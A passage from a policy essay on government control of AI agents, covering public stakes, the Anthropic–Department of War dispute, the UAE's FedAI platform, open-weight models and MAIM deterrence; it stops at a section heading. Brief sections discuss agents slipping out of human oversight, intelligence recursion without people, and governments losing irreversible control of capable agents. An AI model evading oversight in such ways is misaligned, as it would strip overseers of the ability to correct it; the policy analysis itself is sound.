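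These proposals would give the state different degrees of control. A non-voting stake of a tenth of a company's shares would bring in a tenth of any dividend but no say over what the agents do. With exactly half of the votes, the government could block a decision but not force one through. With a majority, it could appoint directors who would accept whatever terms the army wanted. The non-voting stake is therefore enough if the main aim is for the public to share in the profits, but a state that is meant to command the agents needs a majority.

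The argument for state command follows from the more ambitious claims about early mastery. If a company had ten million agents, each better than the best human experts, its board would hold power that voters could neither check nor remove. States do not let even well-run private companies own nuclear arsenals. The argument is serious, but it depends on agents becoming that capable, and it is much weaker for agents that still fall short of a professional on most freelance projects.

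A government that owned AI companies would also have to regulate them, and every order to delay an unsafe product would reduce its own income. If it were also the companies' largest customer, no one involved in the decision would have a clear interest in blocking such a product. Defenders of public ownership can point out that many countries own railways or water companies and still have separate regulators for them. That can work when the public can see failures, such as late trains. It would be harder for secret military systems, where the regulator might be the only outsider who knew what had gone wrong.

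Public ownership also has a practical limit, because researchers can resign. A state that took over data centres and the files containing a trained model would own the current generation of agents, but might struggle to build the next one without those researchers.

A state can avoid some of these problems by building its own platform. In his November 2025 executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, President Trump told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and AI models. The platform is to include agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The government owns the machines and much of the data, and can decide which problems the agents work on without buying a stake in a company.

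But the order also provides for partnerships with private companies. Of the four layers of sovereignty, the government would be strong on data and compute but might still depend on others for models. The Genesis Mission is also about science, and a laboratory can wait a month to replace a model, while an army in combat or a ministry in an epidemic cannot.

### Thierer's case for private enterprise

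Thierer puts nationalisation and government shareholdings in one category, which he calls "AI socialism". He argues that every version is based on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralised experiments. He calls markets a discovery process in which companies try rival products and business models, and the failures are as informative as the successes. Officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical solutions to develop, and he expects them to choose badly. He also sees a threat to free speech. Where AI causes real problems, he would use broad taxes and general regulation.

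Evidence on agent teams gives this argument some support. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the same kind of team greatly helped with financial analysis but hindered performance in Minecraft. So much is still unsettled that an official who chose a single national design in 2026 would quite possibly choose the wrong one. Rival companies can try several designs at once, and customers can abandon the ones that fail.

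The argument is stronger against government control than against a passive stake. A government that only collected a tenth of the profits would not have to choose an orchestrator's design. The effect on the company would be similar to that of a tax, which Thierer prefers.

Competition also requires enough competitors, and ARI observes that only a handful of companies build the models on which everyone else's products run. Those companies have good reasons to protect their own secrets and customers, but less reason to spend money preventing damage to a hospital that is only indirectly connected to them through a chain of contracts. Thierer's answer, general regulation, can address this because a law can require every supplier's agents to be safe without the state owning any of them.

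It helps less when a supplier's product is safe and legal but the supplier will not allow the use the government wants. The US government faced that problem in 2026 with one of its most important AI suppliers.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

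Hegseth responded on 27 February by publicly directing the Department to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and he made the formal finding on 3 March. This label excludes a supplier from government systems, so its purpose is nearly the opposite of that of a critical infrastructure designation. Three days after that finding, the Department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government had normally reserved such measures for foreign adversaries, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026), and the decision put a $200 million contract at risk. President Trump imposed a government-wide ban, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

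The government's position was not entirely consistent. Officials had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. And the Department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while forbidding contractors to use it, which suggests how much it had come to depend on the system. ARI cites press reports that US forces were using Claude in the campaign against Iran at the time.

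Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. It filed both suits on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Department had kept seeking work with Anthropic after applying the label, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but she left the Department free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI noted in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). Axios expected the government to appeal.

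In Washington, the federal appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the other label while it considered the case. It contrasted the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing how the Department obtains vital AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld that label by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations and rejected the claim of retaliation.

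On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported its argument that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment whenever they refuse the Department's demands. Clearinghouse's litigation record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as open in mid-November 2026.

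Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a supplier risk. Lin found no evidence that a company that had openly declined two uses would secretly damage its own product. The appeals court's majority was willing to count the restrictions themselves as a danger. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, defends that view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain about what will work.

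With agents, this concern is practical as well as legal. Ammunition works whatever its maker thinks of the target, but a model may decline a task. If one of thirty sub-agents does so in the middle of an operation, the orchestrator may leave part of the plan undone or reassign the task to another sub-agent that also declines. A commander has good reason to want to know about this risk beforehand. But the Department could have tested for refusals or bought a different model for those tasks, and neither would have required it to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

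This case suggests that neither the state nor the company fully commands a private system that the state depends on. No court ordered Anthropic to supply Claude for the uses it had ruled out, and the Department did not have to keep buying on Anthropic's terms. The Department's bargaining power came largely from being able to turn to another supplier. OpenAI made its own deal with the Department within hours of the government's action, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. If only one company had agents good enough for the job, removing them would have hurt the Department more, and the company could have held out longer.

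Listing AI as critical infrastructure would not have changed this, because the partnerships it creates are voluntary. Under majority public ownership, the government could have removed both restrictions itself, and no outside supplier could have objected to the surveillance of Americans. Whether that is a benefit or a danger depends on how much one trusts the law to restrain the government.

Congress could adopt a simpler remedy than any of the three by writing rules on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance that bind both the Department and every supplier. The Department says that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. With such rules in place, the phrase "any lawful use" would be much less alarming, and companies would have less reason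 to set their own limits on military use.

### Would infrastructure status mean a public rescue?

A supplier can also fail a government by going bankrupt. The Bank of England has warned in its financial stability reports that AI companies increasingly rely on borrowed money, and that if those companies fell sharply in value, lenders' losses could threaten the wider financial system.

Designating an industry as critical infrastructure does not commit the government to paying a company's debts. Banking was already on the US list in September 2008, when the authorities let Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG a day later. They were worried about what each collapse would do to the rest of the financial system, and legal status did not decide either case. The same would probably be true of AI. A heavily indebted cloud company might be rescued to protect its lenders, whether or not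 AI was on the list.

Designation could still change what lenders expect. ARI wants the lead agency to identify "Systemically Important Entities" in AI and to coordinate financing for essential supply chains. ARI intends this to direct security work and speed up construction, but investors could easily take it as a hint that the government would not let those companies fail.

Such a hint has a value, which one can estimate. Suppose that a company borrows for a year, that it has a probability *p* of defaulting, and that lenders would then recover a share *R* of each dollar they lent. If safe bonds pay a rate *f*, lenders who are indifferent to risk will charge the rate *r* at which

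(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) + *pR* = 1 + *f*

If a company has a 5% chance of default, its lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar, and the safe rate is 4%, the company pays about 7.4% to borrow. If lenders come to believe that the government would step in half of the time, their chance of a loss falls to 2.5% and the rate to about 5.6%, which saves the company roughly $1.7 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. Taxpayers carry that risk without having voted for it, and the cheaper credit encourages the company to borrow more. These numbers are illustrative, and the strongest cloud companies are far less likely to default.

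A government that depends on agents can protect the service without protecting the investors. Companies in bankruptcy often keep operating under a court's supervision while shareholders lose everything. To keep an agent platform running, the government would need the trained models, the computing power to run them and enough staff to fix faults. It would not need to pay for the next generation of models, which might have been taking most of a struggling developer's money. The government could prepare for this by requiring essential suppliers to deposit a copy of their models with a trusted third party, and by telling lenders plainly that the arrangement does not cover them.

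## The case for national agent platforms in states that do not lead

Most governments could not rescue a failing AI supplier, because the supplier is beyond their reach. The strongest models come from a few American companies, Chinese models are some months behind, and nearly every other state is a customer. For these states, the case for a national agent platform rests mostly on the risk that the seller or its government will change its mind about supplying them, and has little to do with winning a race.

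A platform here means the software between the ministries and the models. It connects agents to government records, limits what each agent may do, logs its actions and sends each task to a model. A state can own the platform even if it rents the models.

### What a state would gain

The first reason usually given is continuity of service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Email is fairly easy to replace, but agents are harder. A health ministry that lost its supplier would need a new model and would also have to rebuild the instructions, permissions and database connections that made its agents useful. If these are kept on a national platform, only the model has to change. The US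 Department of War gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but a foreign supplier may cut off a ministry without notice.

Control of data matters more with agents than with older software because agents read so widely. A company that hosts a government's agents may hold the government's records and may also be able to see its queries. From a sudden run of queries about antibiotic stocks or bank deposits, an outsider can infer what ministers are worried about.

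A platform can also improve a state's bargaining position. The most that a supplier can charge before a customer leaves is roughly

cost of the fallback + value lost by using it + cost of switching

Suppose a weaker model on national servers would cost $60 million a year, the drop in quality would cost another $20 million, and switching would cost the equivalent of $40 million a year. The foreign supplier can then charge up to $120 million a year. If a common platform cuts the switching cost to $10 million, that limit falls to $90 million, and the state saves money even if it never switches.

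The last argument is that early adopters learn things that latecomers cannot buy. Officials have to find out which records are wrong, which rules contradict each other and which steps nobody needs, and this knowledge stays useful when the model changes. The counter-argument is that models improve so quickly that a state that waits two years can buy better agents for less. Both arguments can be right, which suggests starting early on records and rules while signing short contracts for everything else.

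### The United Arab Emirates' programme

No government has announced a bigger programme than the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 its Cabinet set a two-year target to convert half of the government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt it, which strongly encourages them to deploy agents but gives them little reason to report that an agent does not work.

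In May the Cabinet chose the first services to convert and ordered every ministry to form a team under its minister, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The teams set their own targets and indicators of success. The Cabinet also launched a training programme for 80,000 employees, from ministers to new recruits. Faisal (2026) reports in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* that the government launched four agents that month, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. This detail needs confirmation because it comes from a second-hand account on a technology news site.

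The first implementation phase brought together more than 300 officials from 50 federal entities. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* reports that each entity had 90 days to launch at least one AI-enabled service or operation. Officials were to choose candidates by the number of transactions, the effect on users, the maturity of the process and the state of the data. A separate strategic track began in August with a workshop for more than 100 officials, according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). In September the government launched an AI adviser for the Cabinet, which Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026) describes as a way to make decisions faster and more accurate.

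On 25 November the Cabinet adopted a full strategy and a national platform called FedAI. The Prime Minister described FedAI as unified, secure and sovereign infrastructure for building and running agents, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (*محمد بن راشد*, 2026). Ministries will reach it through a single gateway that lists approved suppliers, existing applications and technical requirements. It will host open models inside the country and let ministries reuse each other's agents. Officials also want it to replace civil servants' unregulated use of tools they find online, and that may be its most immediate benefit.

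The public will see the programme mainly through Mira, a personal assistant due in March 2027. People will ask it for a service in their own words, without having to know which department is responsible.

*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets. The official announcements give partners and dates but no measured results, so the table pairs each target with the evidence that would show whether the government has met it.

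| Target | Results in the announcements up to 27 November 2026 | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of sectors, services and processes use agentic AI by about April 2028 | No share converted so far | Share of cases that agents complete, service by service |
| 80,000 federal employees trained | Programme launched, training partners named | Employees who can find an agent's mistakes in a test |
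| Time for operations and strategy work cut by at least 50% | No times before or after | Typical and slowest times, including corrections and appeals |
| Quality and accuracy of outputs up 90% | No baseline | Error rate in a random sample that people check |
| At least 90% of agentic models and systems inside secure government infrastructure | No count | A list of what runs outside, and what depends on it |

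Some of these targets are hard to interpret. If 80% of a ministry's decisions are correct today, accuracy can rise by at most a quarter, so a 90% improvement presumably means 90% fewer errors. That would cut the error rate from 20% to 2%, which is a demanding but worthwhile goal.

The meaning of "half" depends on whether one counts services or applications. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services and ten of them receive 80% of all applications. It could meet the target by converting 50 of the less-used services, which would affect less than 20% of applications. Converting only the ten most used would affect 80% of applications but miss the target.

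The meaning of "agentic" has also loosened since April, when it meant autonomous execution. By late November, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) described the goal as models "supported by" agentic AI, and the project's Arabic name translates roughly as "assisting AI". Some of this may be due to translation, but an assistant that drafts a decision for an official is much easier to build than an agent that makes it.

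There seems to be no independent audit yet. The closest substitute is Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, which quoted two outsiders soon after the April announcement. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, thought 50% was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users, but expected full autonomy in complex areas to raise problems of trust and accountability. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC thought redesigning workflows and policies would be the hardest part and would take years. Ranjan said the computing capacity was largely in place, while Roushdy expected a shortage of sovereign compute for sensitive work. Both opinions are informed, but neither man had results to examine.

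### How sovereign is FedAI?

Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026) lists all 17 of FedAI's initial partners. Five are American: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Oracle and IBM. Cohere, a model developer, is Canadian. Most of the others are Emirati, including the telecoms operators Etisalat and du, the country's leading AI group, G42, and G42's own companies Core42, Presight and Inception42. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, so the national and foreign partners are less distinct than they appear in the list.

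How sovereign the platform is varies with the four layers of data, compute, models and rules.

The government seems to have fairly good control over **data**. In July, Aletihad (2026) reported an agreement between Inception42 and Microsoft that is meant to keep data processing inside the country. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored in Abu Dhabi. Encrypting stored data with keys that only the government holds would reduce that risk, although agents generally need readable data while they work.

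**Compute** is the weakest layer. The UAE can own the buildings and the chips, but the United States controls exports of advanced chips. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, reports that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, with more on the way. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East links a later relaxation of US chip curbs to Emirati support in the conflict with Iran. If that is right, supply depends partly on foreign policy, and a future disagreement could slow it again.

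The UAE is partly self-sufficient in **models**. FedAI can host open models on Emirati servers, and the country has some of its own, such as Falcon and the Arabic model Jais, which G42 built with a local university and the American chip company Cerebras. Ministries will still depend on foreign developers for the most capable closed models. The 90% target offers limited reassurance because it counts all systems equally, whatever their importance. If a ministry keeps 90 of its 100 agent systems at home, the ten abroad could include the orchestrator that directs all the others.

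The government has most control over the **rules**, since it approves the suppliers and decides what agents may do. According to Faisal, an "Agent Control Tower" will oversee the agents, with continuous audits by AI systems and people. But Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services can gradually change how a model behaves, so a state that controlled its system at launch may lose that control later. Five of the nine companies training federal staff are foreign: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, AWS and Accenture. Employees who learn their work on one company's tools will be reluctant to leave them, which makes it harder to switch suppliers, something a national platform is supposed to make easier.

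*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal from operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty covers jurisdiction, compliance and ownership. Operational sovereignty is the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what to change and carry out the change within physical limits such as power and cooling. FedAI gives the UAE a good deal of legal sovereignty. Nobody outside the government can yet tell how much operational sovereignty it has, but a drill that disconnected every foreign-hosted model for a day would give some idea by showing which services continue.

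### What open-weight models change

The Next Web reported that the Paris company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training.) Once a ministry has downloaded such a model, the developer cannot switch it off remotely or force an update. The ministry can test one version thoroughly and keep it, adapt it to local law, and run it on a network with no outside connection.

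Almost any state can afford the hardware to run a single copy of a trillion-parameter model. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 holds 80, so 13 chips can store the model, and two standard eight-chip servers leave some room for its working memory. At about $30,000 a chip, the 16 chips cost roughly half a million dollars before networking and electricity. Running thousands of agents at once takes many more chips, and a national budget becomes relevant at that scale.

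This gives a state without a leading model less reason to train one at great expense and more reason to build a platform, because a usable fallback now exists but the state has nowhere to run it. It also widens the choice of suppliers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some American allies would rather not put those at the centre of their governments. A European alternative lets them avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing.

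But a downloaded model does not improve on its own. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so fast that a state limited to last year's weights would soon be using agents well below the best available. That would hardly matter for counting medicine stocks, but it could matter a great deal for cyber defence, where the opponent's agents keep improving. Published weights also don't reveal everything about how a developer trained a model, and a ministry that downloads one may acquire faults that nobody has found yet.

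### Britain's stake and NATO's shared layer

Britain has mostly chosen to back companies instead of building one platform for the whole government. Its Sovereign AI unit, which grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, has up to £500 million to support British AI firms and research. The reasoning is that a country with something others need is harder to cut off. The Netherlands, for example, cannot make its own advanced AI chips, but it supplies machines that every maker of those chips needs.

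The sum is small for a state that wants its own compute. If the unit spent all of it on H100s at $30,000 each, it would get about 22,000 chips, or less than a tenth of one zettaFLOPS on Clancy and Naugle's figures. Investing it in a few promising companies might buy influence over part of the industry, though American investors can outbid the unit for any company that does really well. A stake in a start-up will not keep a tax office running if a foreign supplier withdraws. FedAI could help with that next year, while Britain's approach could improve its bargaining position over a decade.

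Allies could also share a system. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a discussion draft for NATO and EU governments, proposes a common layer of agents between each country's private data and the reports that allies see. In one of its examples, a British sensor on the seabed picks up something near an undersea cable. An agent inside the British system would remove the secret details of the sensor and send NATO an alert with the type of threat, its direction and the degree of certainty. The draft describes a "Sovereignty Rheostat" with three dials:

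- **Data custody:** whether raw data stays locked in national systems or allies' agents may query it.
- **Releasability:** who may see the results, from one nation to all of NATO.
- **Agent authority:** whether agents only assist, may recommend, or may direct some actions that do not involve force.

For a purely British counter-terrorism operation, Scale would restrict access to the data and give agents more authority, because there is only one chain of command. For air policing over the Baltic, it would let allies query the data and limit agents to making recommendations.

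Scale cites missile defence as a precedent, in which NATO shares a command system and nations own the interceptors. It concedes that European fears of lock-in and foreign pressure are rational, but argues that separate national systems would become "AI islands" that cannot connect in a crisis. The concern about incompatible systems is fair, but common data formats could address much of it without a common supplier. Scale is a vendor and has a commercial interest in becoming that supplier.

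The dials also control only what allies see of each other, so they don't address what happens if the supplier or its government withdraws. Scale mentions control over updates and "strategic off ramps", but leaves detailed governance to later papers. Allies would also have to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence, much as an orchestrator relies on its sub-agents' summaries. If the British agent wrongly reported 95% certainty, NATO's commanders would have no raw data to check it against.

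### Cost, chips and drones

The announcements on FedAI do not give its cost, but a state can still work out what risk of a cut-off would justify a platform. If the platform costs an extra *C* a year and would reduce the damage from a cut-off by *D*, it is worth buying as insurance when the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds *C*/*D*. If it cost $200 million a year and would avoid $3 billion of damage, the threshold would be about 7%. A 7% yearly chance of a cut-off is high for a close ally of the United States, but perhaps not for a country that expects sanctions.

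The threshold is higher for poorer states because raising taxes has costs of its own. Singh and Sengupta cite an older estimate that each rupee of public money costs India's economy between 1.54 and 2.17 rupees. On those figures, the yearly risk would have to be at least 10% to 14% to justify the same platform. Lower prices and better services would also count in the platform's favour, so its value as insurance need not justify the whole cost. A small state could also share a platform with its neighbours.

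Critics also object that a national platform merely replaces dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign chips. This is largely true, but a chip cutoff takes effect more slowly. A company can cut off access to its models in minutes, whereas if a government stops exporting chips, those already installed keep working. The customer then has perhaps a few years to negotiate or find another source, and that time alone may make the platform worth having.

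Physical exposure is harder to answer, as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres on 1 March 2026 showed. Drones "directly struck" two centres in the UAE, and one that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to an AWS statement carried by the Associated Press (Fortune, 2026). AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power. According to Reuters, the company expected a prolonged recovery, and financial institutions were among the customers affected (*Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, Tuoi Tre News). Kahn (2026) also lists payments among the affected services.

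Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. This design reasonably assumes that accidents rarely disable several zones together, but an enemy can target several at once. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the strikes put two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region out of action. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre failures, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

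Iran confirmed that it had aimed at Amazon's infrastructure, so hosting an American company may have brought some of the danger. But a government-owned data centre full of agents would hardly be safer in a war, particularly if half of the state's work went through it. Requiring all data to stay in the country doesn't help either, because the government would have no copies abroad to use if its own data centres were destroyed. The risk is greater with Mira, which the UAE intends as a single interface for all government services. The old websites and counters would be worth keeping in case an attack disabled it.

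A state can keep its copies in a friendly country. Estonia, for example, backs up essential government records in Luxembourg at a "data embassy", a data centre with legal protections similar to an embassy's. Agents suit this arrangement fairly well. Cruzes rates the running of finished models as moderately portable because operators can reproduce it at another site, whereas training needs thousands of chips working closely together in one place. But the state then depends on its host and on the cables between the two countries.

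### The reply from managed interdependence

Advocates of managed interdependence see Luxembourg's role in Estonia's defence as a model. They argue that no state can own every layer, since even the United States relies on Taiwan for chips, and that a sensible government chooses its dependencies and limits the harm each can do. Singh and Sengupta make this case in the most detail. Both work for Accenture, one of the UAE's training partners, though they write in a personal capacity.

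Their formal model treats openness as a quantity *O* between 0, complete self-reliance, and 1, full integration with foreign systems. Openness brings benefits that gradually level off, *g* ln(1 + *kO*), and a risk that grows in a straight line, *pO*. If a government puts weight α on sovereignty and has sensitivity λ to risk, the best level is where one more step of openness adds as much benefit as risk:

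*O* = (1 − α)*g*/(λ*p*) − 1/*k*

If α = 0.5, *g* = 1, *k* = 4 and λ*p* = 1, the best level of openness is 0.25. If an agreement with the supplier's government halves the risk, so that λ*p* = 0.5, the best level rises to 0.75. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why advocates care so much about guarantees. A credible guarantee can let a state use far more foreign technology at an acceptable risk. Singh and Sengupta's example is the 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42, which came with an assurance agreement between the two governments.

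Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete self-reliance or full openness is rarely best. The formula supports this less firmly than they suggest, because a high enough λ*p* pushes the answer to zero. The straight line is also doubtful, because a government that rents nine unimportant services abroad takes a larger step when it moves its only orchestrator there. An assurance agreement offers the least protection during a serious quarrel between the governments that signed it, when the customer most needs that protection.

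Their practical advice is more convincing than the formula. They recommend that India run models for sensitive public services inside the country, write exit terms into contracts, and keep domestic fallbacks for critical work. They also recommend adapting smaller models for health or farming before trying to build a frontier model. For the Gulf states, they suggest targets that outsiders could check, such as auditing 80% of high-risk systems each year and reporting regularly on whether the behaviour of models behind critical services has changed. The UAE could add both to FedAI and keep all its foreign partners.

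An advocate of national platforms could accept nearly all of this, and the UAE, with its six North American partners, already does much of it. The two sides disagree mainly about how far to trust a contract when relations turn bad. An unsure government can start with the few services that would endanger lives if they failed for a week, put an open-weight model behind each, and keep renting the rest.

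## The case for restraint

Critics want states to give up trying to get so far ahead in AI agents that no rival can respond, because the attempt threatens every rival. They argue that it could start a war, that the winner may not be able to control its agents, and that a government that can control them would need its people's consent much less. A country can accept these arguments and still build its own agent platform so that a foreign supplier cannot cut it off, which threatens nobody. It can also let its health ministry use agents to count medicine stocks.

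### A bid for monopoly invites sabotage

The best-known argument about war comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They describe a standoff called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, later defended it against critics. The reasoning goes like this:

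1. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals cannot rely on a promise of peaceful use. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its own system.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. The United States and China may be only months apart today, but a recursion could turn those months into a gap that nobody can close.
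4. For now, rivals can still interfere. Frontier models need data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, chips from a fragile supply chain, and laboratories that mostly have poor security.
5. A frightened rival will therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly degrading training runs and, if that fails, by bombing the data centres. A state that expects this has much less reason to try for a monopoly.

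Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. To make the standoff less dangerous, they want states to agree on steps of escalation, keep talking about which activities they would not tolerate, and eventually verify what happens in each other's data centres.

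All of this depends on good intelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, questions whether either government could get it. Spies can count chips and data centres, but the counts are a poor guide to progress in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a strong model that it had built cheaply. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, and one might make a breakthrough faster than a foreign government could confirm it. Spying is also risky, because an agency with enough access to monitor a rival's project may also be able to steal it.

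Misjudging a rival's intentions in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might think China was racing to build superintelligence and attack. Agent swarms probably make this confusion worse, because a data centre running a million agents for hospitals and tax offices may look much the same from outside as one running a million agents doing AI research.

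Even a good intelligence agency would raise mostly false alarms if real breakthroughs are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is close to one, and that the agency detects 90% of real cases but also raises an alarm in 10% of ordinary years. About 16% of its alarms would be real (0.018 out of 0.116). Most leaders would not start a war on those odds, but one might if they thought that waiting meant permanent subjection.

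In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, a US research institute, argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and because there is no obvious point at which to attack. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March showed that such buildings are vulnerable, but neither country has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds the condition that rivals must be able to detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds a system smarter than people.

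Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to act. They also say that vague threats can work. US generals have never defined exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That is fairly weak evidence, since rivals may have other reasons to leave the grid alone. However, the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* can still hold if it claims less. *Against racing to AGI* says that sabotage would probably slow AI progress without permanently halting it, and points out that if laboratories learn to resist covert sabotage, missiles will be the only option left.

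These criticisms weaken MAIM as a policy more than they weaken the warning behind it. A race is dangerous if a frightened government attempts sabotage, even if the attempt fails. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether a government would even try. They write that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a race would add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

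Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over years, with no single moment at which a state could gain total dominance. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. He also proposes dispersing and hardening data centres so that an attack could not succeed, much as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) do in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, warn that rivals could see heavy hardening as a drastic escalation, because a state whose project is safe from attack is free to pursue a monopoly. The two sides disagree about whether leaving data centres vulnerable preserves peace or invites attack. Neither wants AI development to stop, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind.

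### The winner may not control the advantage

A state could win the race without a war and still find that the advantage belongs to a private company. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic showed how far a military can come to depend on a supplier's terms. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) raises a related concern about knowledge. Agents are beginning to test the limits of human oversight, while the companies that build them keep much of the power to define the risks and decide how outsiders may examine them. Public investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong and see only what the company chooses to share.

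Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose the health ministry's orchestrator orders the wrong antibiotic. One company trained the model, another rents out the servers, a contractor wrote the instructions, and an official approved the arrangement months ago. The law may hold the official responsible for a mistake he or she could not have foreseen or stopped. In an army, the same arrangement could leave nobody able to answer for an air strike. Csernatoni takes the phrase "Promethean gap" from the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine or answer for.

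Some researchers warn that every government could lose control of very capable agents. *Sovereign Agents*, a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this loss as irreversible.

Governments could meet many of Csernatoni's concerns without giving up the technology. A law could require companies to disclose failures and allow independent testing, and armies could wait for the results. Csernatoni wants defence establishments to act before agent swarms enter the chain of command. In Csernatoni's view, the companies' own calls to slow down are no substitute for such action because they may turn out to be "performative restraint". Csernatoni's case is therefore stronger against rapid adoption than against agents themselves, although a race rewards those who adopt them quickly.

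### A government that needs fewer people

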